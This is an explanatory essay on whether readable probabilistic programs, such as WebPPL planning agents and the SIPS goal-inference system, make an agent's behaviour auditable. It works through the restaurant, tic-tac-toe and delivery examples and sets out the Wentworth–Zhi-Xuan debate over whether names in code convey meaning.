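# Whether readable probabilistic task code makes an agent's behavior auditable

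## A short agent program and what it means to audit it

Programmers can write a decision-making agent as a short probabilistic program. One part of the code gives the likely results of each action, another scores how good each result is, and an algorithm uses both to choose an action. Someone with a little training can read the program in a few minutes. Some researchers think this makes the agent auditable, because a careful reader can find its model of the world and its goals in the source code and tell from them what it will do. Others think the reader learns much less, because names in code can mislead and the algorithm often can't exactly solve the problem the code specifies.

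A program of about thirty lines chooses between an Italian and a French restaurant for a man called Tom. A friend of Tom's who had no part in writing the program can read it before anyone runs it and, with a short calculation, correctly predict how often it will pick the Italian restaurant. People dispute how far this success carries over to agents that do more than choose a restaurant.

Tom's friend is doing a small audit. In an audit, as the term is used here, someone other than the builder examines the agent and arrives at a justified statement about what it will or will not do.

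### The restaurant agent

A probabilistic program makes random choices, so it defines a probability distribution rather than a single output. Its user can condition that distribution on facts or goals. Suppose a program flips three fair coins, and we want to know how likely it is that the first came up heads, given that exactly two did. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, describe conditioning as guess and check. You run the program, keep the run if it fits the known fact, and start over if it doesn't. Three patterns fit (HHT, HTH and THH), and the first coin is heads in two of them, so the answer is 2/3. WebPPL, a small research language built on a subset of JavaScript, does this with an operator called `Infer`, which takes a program with random choices and returns the probability of each value the program might return.

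The same operator can choose an action. The program replaces the unknown coin with an unknown action, draws that action at random, simulates what follows, and conditions on getting the wanted result. The actions left in the surviving runs are the ones that lead to that result. Researchers call this planning as inference, and Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan teach it in the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, with Tom as their example. In their first version, Tom cares only about pizza and only the Italian restaurant serves it, so he eats there in every surviving run.

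Their next version gives both restaurants good nights and bad nights. *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, a teaching page, has the complete agent in one program. In paraphrase:

```
after Italian:  bad 0.2,   good 0.6,  spectacular 0.2     world model
after French:   bad 0.05,  good 0.9,  spectacular 0.05    world model
value of meal:  bad -10,   good 6,    spectacular 8       utility function

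Infer, method "enumerate":                                inference
    draw Italian or French with equal chance
    work out the average value of the meals that follow
    factor(alpha * that average)
    return the restaurant
```

The world model defines which outcomes follow from each action, and with what probability. The utility function assigns each outcome a number. Together they make up the written specification. The indented lines are the decision rule, and "enumerate" names the inference procedure, the algorithm that turns the specification into a distribution over actions. Exact enumeration visits every possible run of the program, which here means six cases, because there are two restaurants with three kinds of meal each.

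The friend can do the same sums by hand:

Italian: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2

French: 0.05 × (−10) + 0.9 × 6 + 0.05 × 8 = 5.3

These averages are the expected utilities, which the `factor` line turns into probabilities. Calling `factor(x)` adds x to the log-probability of a run, which multiplies the run's weight by e to the power x. With α = 1, the Italian restaurant gets a weight of about 24.5 and the French one about 200.3, so the agent picks French with probability 200.3 / (24.5 + 200.3), or about 0.89. This is softmax choice, in which the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(α × its expected utility). At α = 0, it picks each restaurant with probability 0.5. At α = 10, the chance of Italian falls below one in a billion. Evans and colleagues want the noise partly because they aim to infer people's preferences from their choices, and people don't always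 take the best option. They advise a large α for an agent that is supposed to act optimally.

Running the program gives the answer for one set of numbers. By reading it, the friend can work out, with one line of algebra, that the French restaurant stays ahead as long as Tom values a spectacular meal at less than 22 and everything else stays the same. This result covers a whole family of agents.

Small edits can change the agent's behavior a lot, though. If the programmer replaces the `factor` line with a condition that the meal be spectacular, the agent picks Italian 80 percent of the time, because the Italian restaurant is four times as likely to serve a spectacular meal. Conditioning on the best result favors the action most likely to produce it, so the one-in-five chance of a bad meal no longer affects the choice.

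Agents in this style are older than WebPPL. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2008) introduced a Lisp-based language of the same name and included planning by inference among its examples. Goodman and colleagues also claimed "descriptive clarity" for formal modeling languages in general, but being able to write a model down clearly doesn't guarantee that a reader can predict what it will do. *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (2022) places WebPPL in the tradition of Church, alongside the languages Anglican and Turing. The book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, with chapters dated from 2016 to 2019, collected agent programs into a course, and FlipPy's *Sequential Decision Making* carries the book's approach over to Python.

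WebPPL does help a reader by leaving out loops and variable reassignment. Its designers omitted them to make inference easier to implement, but the omission also means that a name keeps one definition throughout its scope, so the reader can always replace the name with its definition.

### Planning several steps ahead

Tom's problem ends after one choice. In longer problems the value of an action now depends on what the agent does next, and Evans and colleagues deal with this by having the agent simulate its own future self. The score of an action is its immediate utility plus the average score of whatever follows:

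EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[ EU(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state and a is the action. The next state s′ comes from the world model, and the next action a′ comes from the agent's softmax rule in s′, so the agent allows for its own later mistakes. In the code, the functions `act` and `expectedUtility` choose actions and score them, respectively, and call each other until time runs out. The agent's horizon is the number of future steps it takes into account.

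The book's smallest example puts the agent on a line of whole numbers. It starts at 0, can step left, step right or stay, and earns 1 for each step that begins at 3. Given four actions there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sequences, and only the three that open with right, right, right get to 3 in time to score. The agent goes right. (Given three actions, no sequence scores and it picks its first move at random.)

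A reader could work out the restaurant program's behavior from its text with a short sum. A planning agent is harder to read, even in a program this short, because no line states its route, and the route can depend on a number that looks minor. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a hiker named Alice can reach a good viewpoint by a short path along the top of a steep hill or by a longer way round. The viewpoint has a utility of 10, a fall has −10, and each step has −0.1. On firm ground, Alice's first move is to the right, along the hill. When the ground is slippery, with a one-in-ten chance of sliding sideways at each step, her first move is up, away from the hill. The utilities are the same in both programs. A reader could probably guess the direction of this effect, but would have to do the calculation or run the code to know whether a one-in-ten chance is enough to cause it.

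The calculation quickly becomes impractical. An agent that can move up, down, left or right at every step has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible action sequences over 20 steps. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need almost 13 days to choose the first move. For 30 steps, it would need more than 36,000 years. These figures assume a world without chance, in which each sequence has exactly one result.

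Most of that work is repetition. On the number line, an agent can be back at 0 after two moves by staying twice, going left and returning, or going right and returning. The plain program solves the rest of the problem again for each route, although the answer is the same. A cache stores the answer for each combination of state and remaining time so the program can reuse it. In WebPPL, this means wrapping each of the two functions in `dp.cache`. Running time then grows as a polynomial in the number of states and steps. The book's street map, on which a man called Bob looks for somewhere to eat, has 20 cells that aren't walls. With 4 possible moves at each of 20 steps, the cached program computes at most 20 × 20 × 4 = 1,600 scores, instead of evaluating 1.1 trillion sequences.

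So caching makes exact enumeration feasible when there are few distinct states, but it stops helping when the number of states grows too large. If the agent has 30 parcels to deliver, there are about 1.07 billion combinations of delivered and undelivered parcels, even before counting the agent's possible locations. The program barely gets longer, because it only needs a list of 30 parcels.

Hidden information has a similar effect. An agent that can't see the full state of the world has to plan over its beliefs, which are probabilities that change with every observation. FlipPy uses a standard puzzle with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent may listen before it opens a door, and it hears the roar from the correct side 85 percent of the time. After one roar from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises from 0.5 to 0.85, and after a second it is about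 0.97. The world has only two states, but the number of possible beliefs grows with every extra chance to listen. Many histories in this puzzle lead to the same belief, so a cache still saves work. In richer problems, different histories mostly lead to different beliefs, so cached results can rarely be reused. Evans and colleagues write that caching methods help with such problems but do "not tame the beast", and that many of these problems are short to describe but can't be solved optimally in practice.

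That last observation matters more for auditing than the trillion does, because it means a program can be short enough to read easily and still be arbitrarily hard to solve. When enumeration is infeasible, builders usually either use a sampler, which estimates the answer from a limited number of random runs and can get it wrong, or shorten the horizon, which leaves out later consequences. In both cases, the agent that runs may differ from the one the written specification describes.

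### What an auditor may ask

Someone who audits a program like this may want to know whether the written specification matches what the designer wants, whether the inference procedure computes what the specification implies, or whether the running system behaves in the world as it does on paper. People tend to use the word "transparent" without distinguishing these questions. The dispute over readable agents is mostly about whether reading the code can answer the last two.

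Reading the code works best for checking whether the specification matches what the designer wants. Tom can look at the table, see −10 next to "bad", and object that one poor dinner isn't that awful, all without running the program. This check is still not easy, because Evans and colleagues note that a suitable utility function is often hard to write down, and readers can only catch problems they think to look for.

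An agent's intended behavior is what it would do if its written specification were solved exactly over the full horizon. Its actual behavior is what the running system does, given its inference procedure, computing budget, horizon and random seed. The two are the same for the restaurant agent under enumeration, which chooses French 89 percent of the time. They can differ for other agents or inference methods, and the program's text may not show which algorithm is running. The version of Tom's agent in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* calls `Infer` without naming a method. According to WebPPL's *Inference* page, the language then uses a decision tree to choose among enumeration and several samplers, based partly on whether enumeration would finish in reasonable time. A programmer who enlarges the world model could therefore switch the agent from exact answers to estimates without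 changing the line that calls `Infer`.

When the program text does name an inference method, changing that one word can greatly change the agent's behavior. WebPPL's *Methods* page lists an option called "forward", which runs the program repeatedly and ignores every `factor` statement. This is useful for seeing what a model produces before any conditioning. But if "forward" replaces "enumerate" in the outer call of Tom's agent, the utility function no longer has any influence, and the agent picks each restaurant half the time. The samplers on the same page take 100 samples by default, and a program that relies on this default doesn't show the number.

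A reader who knows the language can catch some of these faults, such as the "forward" option. They can also catch a subtler mistake, in which the programmer applies `factor` to the value of one simulated meal instead of the average over meals. The agent then picks Italian about 62 percent of the time, even though the world model and utility function are unchanged and enumeration is still exact. This happens because each meal is now weighted by the exponential of its value, so a spectacular meal counts more than seven times as much as a good one, and the Italian restaurant serves more spectacular meals. The two versions differ by a few words, and both look reasonable at a glance. Even a careful reading of the code will not show how far off a particular set of 100 random samples is.

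An auditor also has to check the program's assumptions about the world. The program gives a bad night at the French restaurant a probability of 0.05, but it is no evidence that this figure is right. Most textbook examples hide this problem because they use a single `transition` function as both the agent's world model and the simulated world in which the agent acts, so the two always match. *Social cognition*, a chapter of teaching material in WebPPL, separates them. In its example, Sally wants a cookie from a vending machine and presses button a, although a usually gives a bagel and b usually gives a cookie. To explain her choice, the program contains two vending machines, one for what Sally believes and one for what actually comes out. Outside a textbook, an auditor has only the agent's model in writing and has to learn how the world behaves through observation. In Tom's case, that means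 observing a fair number of dinners at the restaurant.

The auditor also has to decide which code counts as part of the program. Later chapters of *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* use ready-made agents and grid environments from a companion library, webppl-agents, so the code on the page leaves out some of the code that chooses the action. The library in turn relies on WebPPL's implementation of `Infer`, which few readers of a thirty-line agent will open.

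## The view that readable code makes the agent auditable

Tan Zhi-Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, builds assistants that work out what a person wants and then help. On a personal homepage, Zhi-Xuan describes the aim as "more auditable AI systems with stronger algorithmic guarantees". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has a similar aim he calls well-founded AI. He told Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* in 2023 that people should be able to understand rigorously how such a system works, "what it knows, what it wants, and what it will do". Tom's restaurant program keeps what the agent knows in a table of probabilities and what it wants in a table of values, but a reader has to derive what it will do because neither table contains it.

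In his *Safe AI* slides, Russell (2023) proposed deriving an agent's properties from "well-defined components and composition structures", with probabilistic programming languages as one possible foundation. He also wanted the underlying software to be verified, which takes more than readable source code. In a podcast interview summarized in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), he still contrasts programs with trained networks, but he argues that programs can express more, not that people can read them more easily.

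People who write agent programs usually claim less than auditability. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote that implementing an agent as a probabilistic program "clarifies our assumptions", and that a "succinct functional program" could capture every agent they studied and was easy to extend. Evans had already called this kind of implementation concise and extendable in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*. These authors wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices, so they needed models they could vary quickly. They didn't claim that an outsider could audit an agent by reading its code. The case for auditing combines their observations about clarity with the aims of Zhi-Xuan and Russell.

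### What separate parts let a reader do

In the restaurant program, `transition` contains the probabilities and `utility` contains the values, and neither function mentions the other. Suppose Tom gets food poisoning and decides that a bad meal is worth −100 instead of −10. His friend changes one number and redoes the sums:

Italian: 0.2 × (−100) + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = −14.8

French: 0.05 × (−100) + 0.9 × 6 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.8

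The French restaurant's lead grows from 2.1 to 15.6. The friend could have predicted this without redoing the sums, because each point taken off the value of a bad meal lowers the Italian restaurant's score by 0.2 and the French one's by 0.05. The lead therefore grows by 0.15 per point, or 13.5 in all.

With α = 1, the chance that the agent picks Italian falls from about one in nine to about one in six million. The edit also makes the agent's choices much less noisy, because softmax choice depends on the size of the gap. A programmer who wanted the stronger dislike of bad meals but the same amount of noise would also have to lower α. In the variant of Tom's agent that conditions on a spectacular meal, the edit would change nothing, because that program never uses the utility function. The friend therefore has to read the decision rule too in order to predict what an edit will do.

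The world model can also change while the values stay fixed. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* includes an exercise in which readers adjust the probabilities until the agent chooses Italian. With the original values, a good night is worth 16 points more than a bad one, so making up the 2.1-point gap requires about 13 percent of the Italian restaurant's nights to change from bad to good. The restaurant scores higher once fewer than about 7 percent of its nights are bad.

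A reader can also run the world model alone. In the book's chapter on tic-tac-toe, the authors put an o on a board and look at the result, then check that the program recognizes a full row of x as a win. They add a player only after these checks. An auditor could test a larger world model in the same way, checking what an action leads to before looking at how the agent chooses.

Vikash Mansinghka, who leads the MIT group where Zhi-Xuan did a PhD, makes a similar argument about data. His group's GenSQL lets people query a probabilistic model of a database, and MIT's article about it emphasizes that users can read and edit these models. Mansinghka wants a language that helps people learn "the coherent questions you can ask a computer" with such a model. But GenSQL's models have no goals and take no actions, so they support only the claim that people can question a world model.

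Keeping the parts separate also lets different people check different parts. Russell's slides include a short program for detecting fake accounts. Its prior implies that on average about 95 percent of people are honest, and it assumes each honest person has exactly one login. A network administrator who knows nothing about inference could object that honest people often have both a work account and a private one. In a trained detector, the same assumption might be spread across millions of weights, and the administrator would have no specific line to object to.

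Some assumptions appear as named parameters. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman model impatience by multiplying the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 55 today, so the agent takes $100 now. For a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, it compares 100/31 ≈ 3.23 with 110/32 ≈ 3.44 and prefers to wait. On day 30, it takes the $100 instead. This reversal happens for any k above 0.1, which a reader can work out from the one line that contains k.

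The book's later chapters describe an agent with six such items: a utility function, α, initial beliefs, k, a switch for whether the agent foresees its own impatience, and a limit on how far ahead it looks. Two agents with the same utility function can behave differently. If a task is due in 30 days, a patient agent does it at once, while an impatient one that doesn't foresee its own impatience puts it off until the last day. An auditor who read only the utility function would expect the same behavior from both.

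The foresight switch in Evans and colleagues' agent lets a programmer change the agent's behavior without changing the world model, the utility function or k. When the agent simulates its future self, the code passes along a delay. If the delay keeps growing, the agent wrongly assumes that its future self will weigh rewards as it does now. It sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If the programmer resets the delay to 0, the agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop.

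In *The Principles and Practice of Probabilistic Programming*, Goodman argues that complex models need tools for abstraction and composition for the same reason large programs do. The donut example supports this from a programmer's point of view. It helps an auditor less, because a reader who doesn't know the theory would have trouble guessing from a 0 in a function call that the agent will take the long way round.

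Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, recalled that for most of AI's history, researchers designed systems from components they understood mathematically and could usually tell in advance whether a design change would improve performance. This is evidence that composing systems from understood components helps builders, who know their systems well. An outside auditor has to predict what a system will do in a particular case, which is harder.

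### Locating a fault

Separating the written specification from the inference procedure should also help an auditor explain a bad action. Because different procedures can solve the same written problem, the auditor can shrink the problem until exact enumeration is feasible and solve it that way. If the agent still chooses the bad action, the specification is at fault. If the bad action disappears, the auditor should suspect the inference procedure.

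Tic-tac-toe shows how the test can go wrong. The book's first player looks only at the board right after its own move, and assigns 10 to a win, 0 to a draw and −10 to a loss. Suppose o holds the top-left and top-middle squares, x holds the center, and it is x's turn. No move wins immediately, so all six free squares score 0 and the player blocks o only one time in six. The player makes bad moves even though the enumeration is exact, so the auditor would blame the specification, although the rules and values are correct.

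The book's next player differs from the first by one call in the function that chooses a move. It calls `simulate`, which plays out the rest of the game, instead of `transition`, which makes a single move. This second player blocks more than 99 times in 100. So an exact solution tests the specification only if the agent plans over the full horizon and the decision rule is right.

Trained neural policies, which map observations directly to actions, are harder to diagnose. Testers can compare a policy's actions with the exact solution of a small environment, and they may have the reward function used in training. But if the policy acts badly, the cause could be the reward function, the training data, too little training, or a goal the network learned instead of the intended one. Testers can't replace one of these in the finished network and keep the others. A smaller network can't replace the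 small exact version, because it has different weights and may have learned something else. An auditor with a well-designed sampler can also increase the number of samples and expect the answer to approach the one the specification implies, whereas a trained policy has no comparable setting.

In 2023, Russell told the Senate that trained networks are black boxes because, although researchers can examine them, "their internals are largely impossible to understand". That claim now looks too strong. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page on his project lists a 2024 paper he co-wrote, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Researchers can recover some of a network's structure, but doing so takes a research project.

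Many systems mix the two approaches. Russell's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which searches a tree of future moves and uses neural networks to choose branches and evaluate positions. An auditor can read the search, but the values it relies on come from networks that nobody can read in the same way.

Shrinking a problem can also hide a fault in the specification. Suppose a delivery agent earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers by noon and loses 20 for driving through a pedestrian street. If it takes that street, all the parcels arrive on time. Otherwise, none do. With 4 parcels, the agent would gain 4 points and lose 20, so it stays out. With 30 parcels, it would gain 30 points and lose 20, so it drives through.

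An auditor who solved the 4-parcel version exactly would see the bad action disappear and blame the sampler, which was working correctly. Exact solutions for 5, 10 and 15 parcels would also look fine. Reading the utility function would work better, because simple arithmetic shows that the penalty stops working above 20 parcels. It would also help to run the sampler on the small version, because an auditor who changes both the problem size and the inference method can't tell which change caused a difference.

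### Goal inference with readable planners

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a working system along these lines. It infers an agent's goal from its actions, even when the agent plans badly. In one test domain, an agent moves through a maze with three gems, locked doors and single-use keys. An agent that wants the blue gem may use its first key on the nearest door and find out too late that it should have collected two other keys first. A system that assumes nearly optimal choices has trouble explaining this mistake.

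The agent is written in Gen, a probabilistic programming system that lets users program the inference as well as the model. A function called `UPDATE-PLAN` checks whether the agent's current plan covers the present situation. If it does, the agent keeps the plan. Otherwise the function draws a random search budget, searches until the budget runs out, and adds a partial plan that leads to a promising state. `SELECT-ACTION` then looks up the next action in the plan.

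Two parameters control the budget. After examining each state, the planner continues with probability q, and it stops at the r-th failure to continue. With the authors' standard values, q = 0.95 and r = 2, it examines 38 states on average. A third parameter, γ, sets how often the search explores a less promising state. The world model is in a separate file, written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), that lists what each action requires and what it changes.

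To infer the goal, the system runs many copies of this agent program. Each copy has a guess about the goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the watched agent acts, the system gives more weight to copies that fit the action. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it. The authors call the method Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS.

They compared SIPS with a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to compute a full policy for every possible goal before it interprets any actions. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's actions, and the average computing time per action.

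| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS correct | Baseline correct | SIPS time | Baseline time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 s | 0.16 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 s | 154 s |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 s | 63.6 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 s | 1,069 s |

The baseline did no better than chance in the maze and in Intrusion Detection, mostly because it ran out of iterations before it had usable policies. A second baseline received the full action sequences in advance, which isn't possible in real use, and was more accurate than SIPS at this stage in all four domains. The results show that a readable planner can infer goals while an agent is still acting, with less computation than a full-policy method needs in larger domains, but they don't show that the planner is the most accurate model available.

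An auditor can inspect a lot in this design. The PDDL file shows whether opening a door uses up a key, and another part of the program lists the candidate goals and their initial probabilities. While the system runs, an auditor can look up the goal and partial plan in each copy to see what the system predicts the agent will do next. In the paper's pilot study, eight people watched ten action sequences and judged the agent's goal. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the second baseline. The participants saw the actions but not the code, so the study doesn't measure how well anyone can predict an agent's behavior from its program.

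The 2020 experiments covered only short lists of goals and worlds without chance, although the system also supports actions with random results. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* describes a later version that matched the accuracy of exact inference with up to 800 possible goals. Finding faults requires checks like this comparison of the sampler with exact inference, and 800 goals is a much harder test than three. Zhi-Xuan's PDDL software can run the same world model through an interpreter, which is better for debugging, or a compiler, which is faster.

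According to the statement, plans also come "with correctness guarantees". These guarantees are relative to the written world model, so some safety proposals call for grading world models by how thoroughly people have audited them.

A later assistant, CLIPS, uses a language model to estimate how likely a person with a given plan is to say a particular sentence. Nobody can read the language model the way they can read the PDDL file, but an auditor can see where the model's estimate enters the program and can test the model separately by giving it plans and sentences.

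In the grant proposal *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, Zhi-Xuan (2025) acknowledges that intractable computation and a lack of accessible tools have held this approach back, but argues that both problems now have solutions. *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (Lummis, 2025) announced a talk by Zhi-Xuan on the work for a seminar series about AI with safety guarantees. The published results measure speed, accuracy and agreement with human judgments, but not whether an outsider can predict from the code what the agent will do.

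### Whether visible settings are enough

A defender of readable code can answer the worry about inference by pointing out that the inference settings are also in the code. In *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, the call that averages over meals specifies enumeration as its method, and the agent function takes α as an argument. The book's list of six items includes the planning limit, and `UPDATE-PLAN` lists its planner and the parameters of its search.

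Mansinghka's work supports this reply. Gradient Flow's *Introducing model-based thinking into AI systems*, the introduction to an interview with him, describes probabilistic programming as a family of tools that distinguish models from inference procedures. Gen lets programmers write out the inference procedure, so an auditor can read it too.

A good way to deal with hidden defaults is for an auditor to require every program to name its inference method, sample count, horizon and language version. The version matters because defaults can change. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* uses a copy of WebPPL frozen at a 2019 build, since WebPPL is no longer actively maintained.

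But a reader can see a setting without knowing how it affects the agent's choices. Suppose Tom's agent estimates the average value of each restaurant from 1,000 simulated meals. With the original numbers, 1,000 samples are plenty, because the gap between the restaurants is about nine times the typical error in estimating it. Now suppose the program still uses 1,000 samples, but one French meal in 10,000 gives Tom an allergic reaction with a utility of −100,000. The French restaurant's expected utility falls to about −4.7, and an agent that calculates expected utility exactly picks Italian more than 99.9 percent of the time. The sampling agent simulates no reaction in about 90 percent of its runs, and in those runs it usually picks French.

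*Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that finds a random path around obstacles, shortens it by repeated small adjustments, and can start over several times and keep the shortest result. The paper plots 60 runs for each of three settings. With one start and no adjustments, the paths spread over several routes. With one start and 1,000 adjustments, they gathered on routes that small changes couldn't improve. With 10 starts and 1,000 adjustments, they settled on the best route overall. Both numbers are easy to find in the program, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues needed the runs to show how they affect the paths.

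The same paper's examples each take under 50 lines of probabilistic code, not counting the path planner, which the authors wrote in C and which may make thousands of random choices in a single run.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured SIPS's accuracy when the watched agent's settings differ from those SIPS assumes. In the maze, lowering q from 0.95 to 0.8 cuts the average search from 38 states to 8, and accuracy fell from 73 to 53 percent. Raising r from 2 to 4 doubles the average search, but accuracy stayed at 73 percent. In Block Words, giving the agent a cruder estimate of its distance from the goal cut accuracy from 87 to 43 percent. These figures are an indirect measure of how much the agent's behavior changed, partly because erratic agents are harder to interpret under any settings. Still, a reader who saw only the parameter list would have had little reason to expect doubling the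 search to matter so much less than changing the distance estimate.

Sometimes a formula gives the effect of a setting. If an event has probability p, 1,000 independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Tom's friend can use this formula because the 1 in 10,000 is written in the program. In a planning problem, the chance of a disaster may depend on twenty uncertain steps and on what the agent does at each of them, so it isn't written anywhere in the program. To judge whether 1,000 samples are enough, the auditor would first have to estimate that chance some other way.

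## The view that readable names do not show what a program represents

Tom's friend could predict the restaurant agent's choices partly because the program contains words like "French" and "bad". The programmer chose those words, and the program would compute the same numbers if someone replaced each of them with a random string throughout the code. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argued that labels like these are much of the reason logical and probabilistic models look clear. He argued that without the labels, such models are no easier to understand than neural networks.

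Wentworth's example is a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect. Arrows run from the season to rain and to a sprinkler, because it rains more in spring and people water more in summer. Both have arrows to a wet sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Most people can follow this at once. Wentworth then keeps the mathematics but changes the words, so that the season affects the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both of those affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much he gets done the next day. The mathematics would still be the same with a random string in each box, but few people would call the diagram clear.

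Wentworth agrees that a causal diagram only has to describe how some quantities depend on others, and that connecting them to real sidewalks is a separate job, but thinks interpretability is about that separate job. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they count it as a success because they have learned what the neuron corresponds to. To learn the same thing about a node called "tree", they would have to ignore the name and check whether the node tracks trees. Wentworth thinks this is as hard for the node as for the neuron. The name can also lead people to assume they already understand the node, a mistake they would not make with an unlabeled neuron.

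In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about the names used in AI programs. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, he wrote in a passage Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that it implements some part of understanding. He called names like UNDERSTAND wishful mnemonics. Mitchell finds them in the names of tests too. After machines beat the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a headline announced that a model had outperformed humans at understanding language, although the benchmark tested only a limited version of that ability.

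A careful reader can often catch the kind of name McDermott had in mind by reading the code. For example, the faulty version of Tom's agent scores one simulated meal instead of the average over meals, but its programmer might well have called the scoring function `expectedUtility`. A reader who trusted that name would predict that the agent chooses French 89 percent of the time, when the true figure is about 38 percent. If the function were called `G0034`, the reader would have to look inside and would find no average there. But reading the code cannot settle whether "bad" describes the dinners Tom dislikes, and Wentworth is worried about names of this kind.

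### The restaurant agent without its names

Here is Tom's program again, with its functions renamed f, g and h and its other labels replaced by letters:

```
f(A):   P 0.2,    Q 0.6,   R 0.2
f(B):   P 0.05,   Q 0.9,   R 0.05
g:      P -10,    Q 6,     R 8

h, method "enumerate":
    draw A or B with equal chance
    work out the average of g over f
    factor(alpha * that average)
    return A or B
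```

A reader who has never heard of Tom can still repeat the friend's arithmetic and get the same results, 3.2 for A and 5.3 for B. The reader can also see that the program enumerates every case, so sampling error can't affect the answer.

They would probably guess that f is a world model and g a utility function, because the numbers in each row of f add up to 1 and the program favors the option with the higher average of g, but they could be wrong. Suppose A and B are two investment funds, and f lists the share of each fund's money in three kinds of asset. If those assets return −10, 6 and 8 percent, the funds return 3.2 and 5.3 percent. The arithmetic is the same, but the numbers in f, such as 0.2, are now shares of money rather than probabilities.

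Without the names, Tom can't tell that the −10 is for one poor dinner, so he can't object that it is too harsh. Nobody can check the 0.05 by eating at the restaurant, because the program no longer shows which restaurant it refers to. An auditor could still verify that the inference procedure computes what the specification implies, but not whether the specification matches what Tom wants or whether the world behaves as the program assumes.

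Wrong names can do more harm than missing ones. Suppose a programmer swaps "Italian" and "French" throughout the code, but the booking system still sends option A to the Italian restaurant and option B to the French one. The code would be just as readable, but the friend would predict that the agent usually books the Italian restaurant when it usually books the French one. To find the mistake, the friend would have to trace the option into the booking system or watch a few bookings.

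So a label is useful only to the extent that it is connected to something outside the program. One commenter on Wentworth's post raised a related objection to the random strings, arguing that data come with labels, so a model without them is a model of some unknown process rather than of rain. The diagram does imply that once you know whether the sidewalk is wet, the season gives you no further information about whether it is slippery. Anyone with the records could test this, even with a random string in every box, as long as they knew which column each string referred to.

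Another commenter, Alex Khripin, pointed out that in hand-written systems a reader can often trace a label to its source. "Season" may come from a calendar, and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Khripin also described a crude tree detector that looks for green pixels. It fails in autumn, but anyone who reads the code can predict this, so Khripin called it interpretable. Wentworth replied that he would call it uninterpretable, because anyone who interprets it as a tree detector is mistaken.

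Khripin's usage is more helpful for an audit, because an auditor wants to know when the detector will fail. But the reader learns this from the pixel test and the camera, not from the name "tree". In Tom's program, the meaning of "bad" depends only on the programmer's opinion of what Tom would call a bad meal, not on a camera or calendar.

### Structure that survives without names

Zhi-Xuan, whose goal-inference work relies on readable world models, also replied in the comments. Zhi-Xuan accepted that learned programs often have uninformative variable names, but distinguished interpretable names from interpretable structure. A program has interpretable structure if a reader can tell how its parts work together, even without knowing what they stand for.

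One of Zhi-Xuan's examples was a 2019 system by Saad and colleagues that writes small programs to describe a series of measurements, such as a shop's monthly sales. It builds them from components such as a steady trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. To judge whether the series repeats, a user can check how many of the likely programs contain the repeating component. The word "repeating" can be trusted here because it refers to a mathematical property of the component, which anyone can verify from the code.

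As a remedy for missing names, Zhi-Xuan pointed to language models that make deliberately scrambled code readable again. A language model could probably suggest `utility` for `g` in the renamed restaurant program, but it couldn't infer that `B` is French, because the program doesn't contain that fact.

A different commenter said researchers would call it huge progress to discover that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on an enormous web of probabilities, even if they couldn't say what any node stood for. People who build probabilistic programs know this about their systems from the start. Wentworth partly accepted the argument. The argument also fits the method of locating faults by solving a smaller version of the problem exactly, which works just as well when the names are f, g and h. The auditor needs readable names only to decide which actions count as bad.

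Wentworth wrote that variables in large programs written by hand also drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are examples of this. Zhi-Xuan was more optimistic about large programs, citing the Unity game engine, which simulates a physical world for video games; Pixar's RenderMan, which models light and image formation; and GLEAMviz, which simulates the global spread of epidemics. Zhi-Xuan considers such models far more interpretable than learned neural ones, even when they are too complex for any one person to understand.

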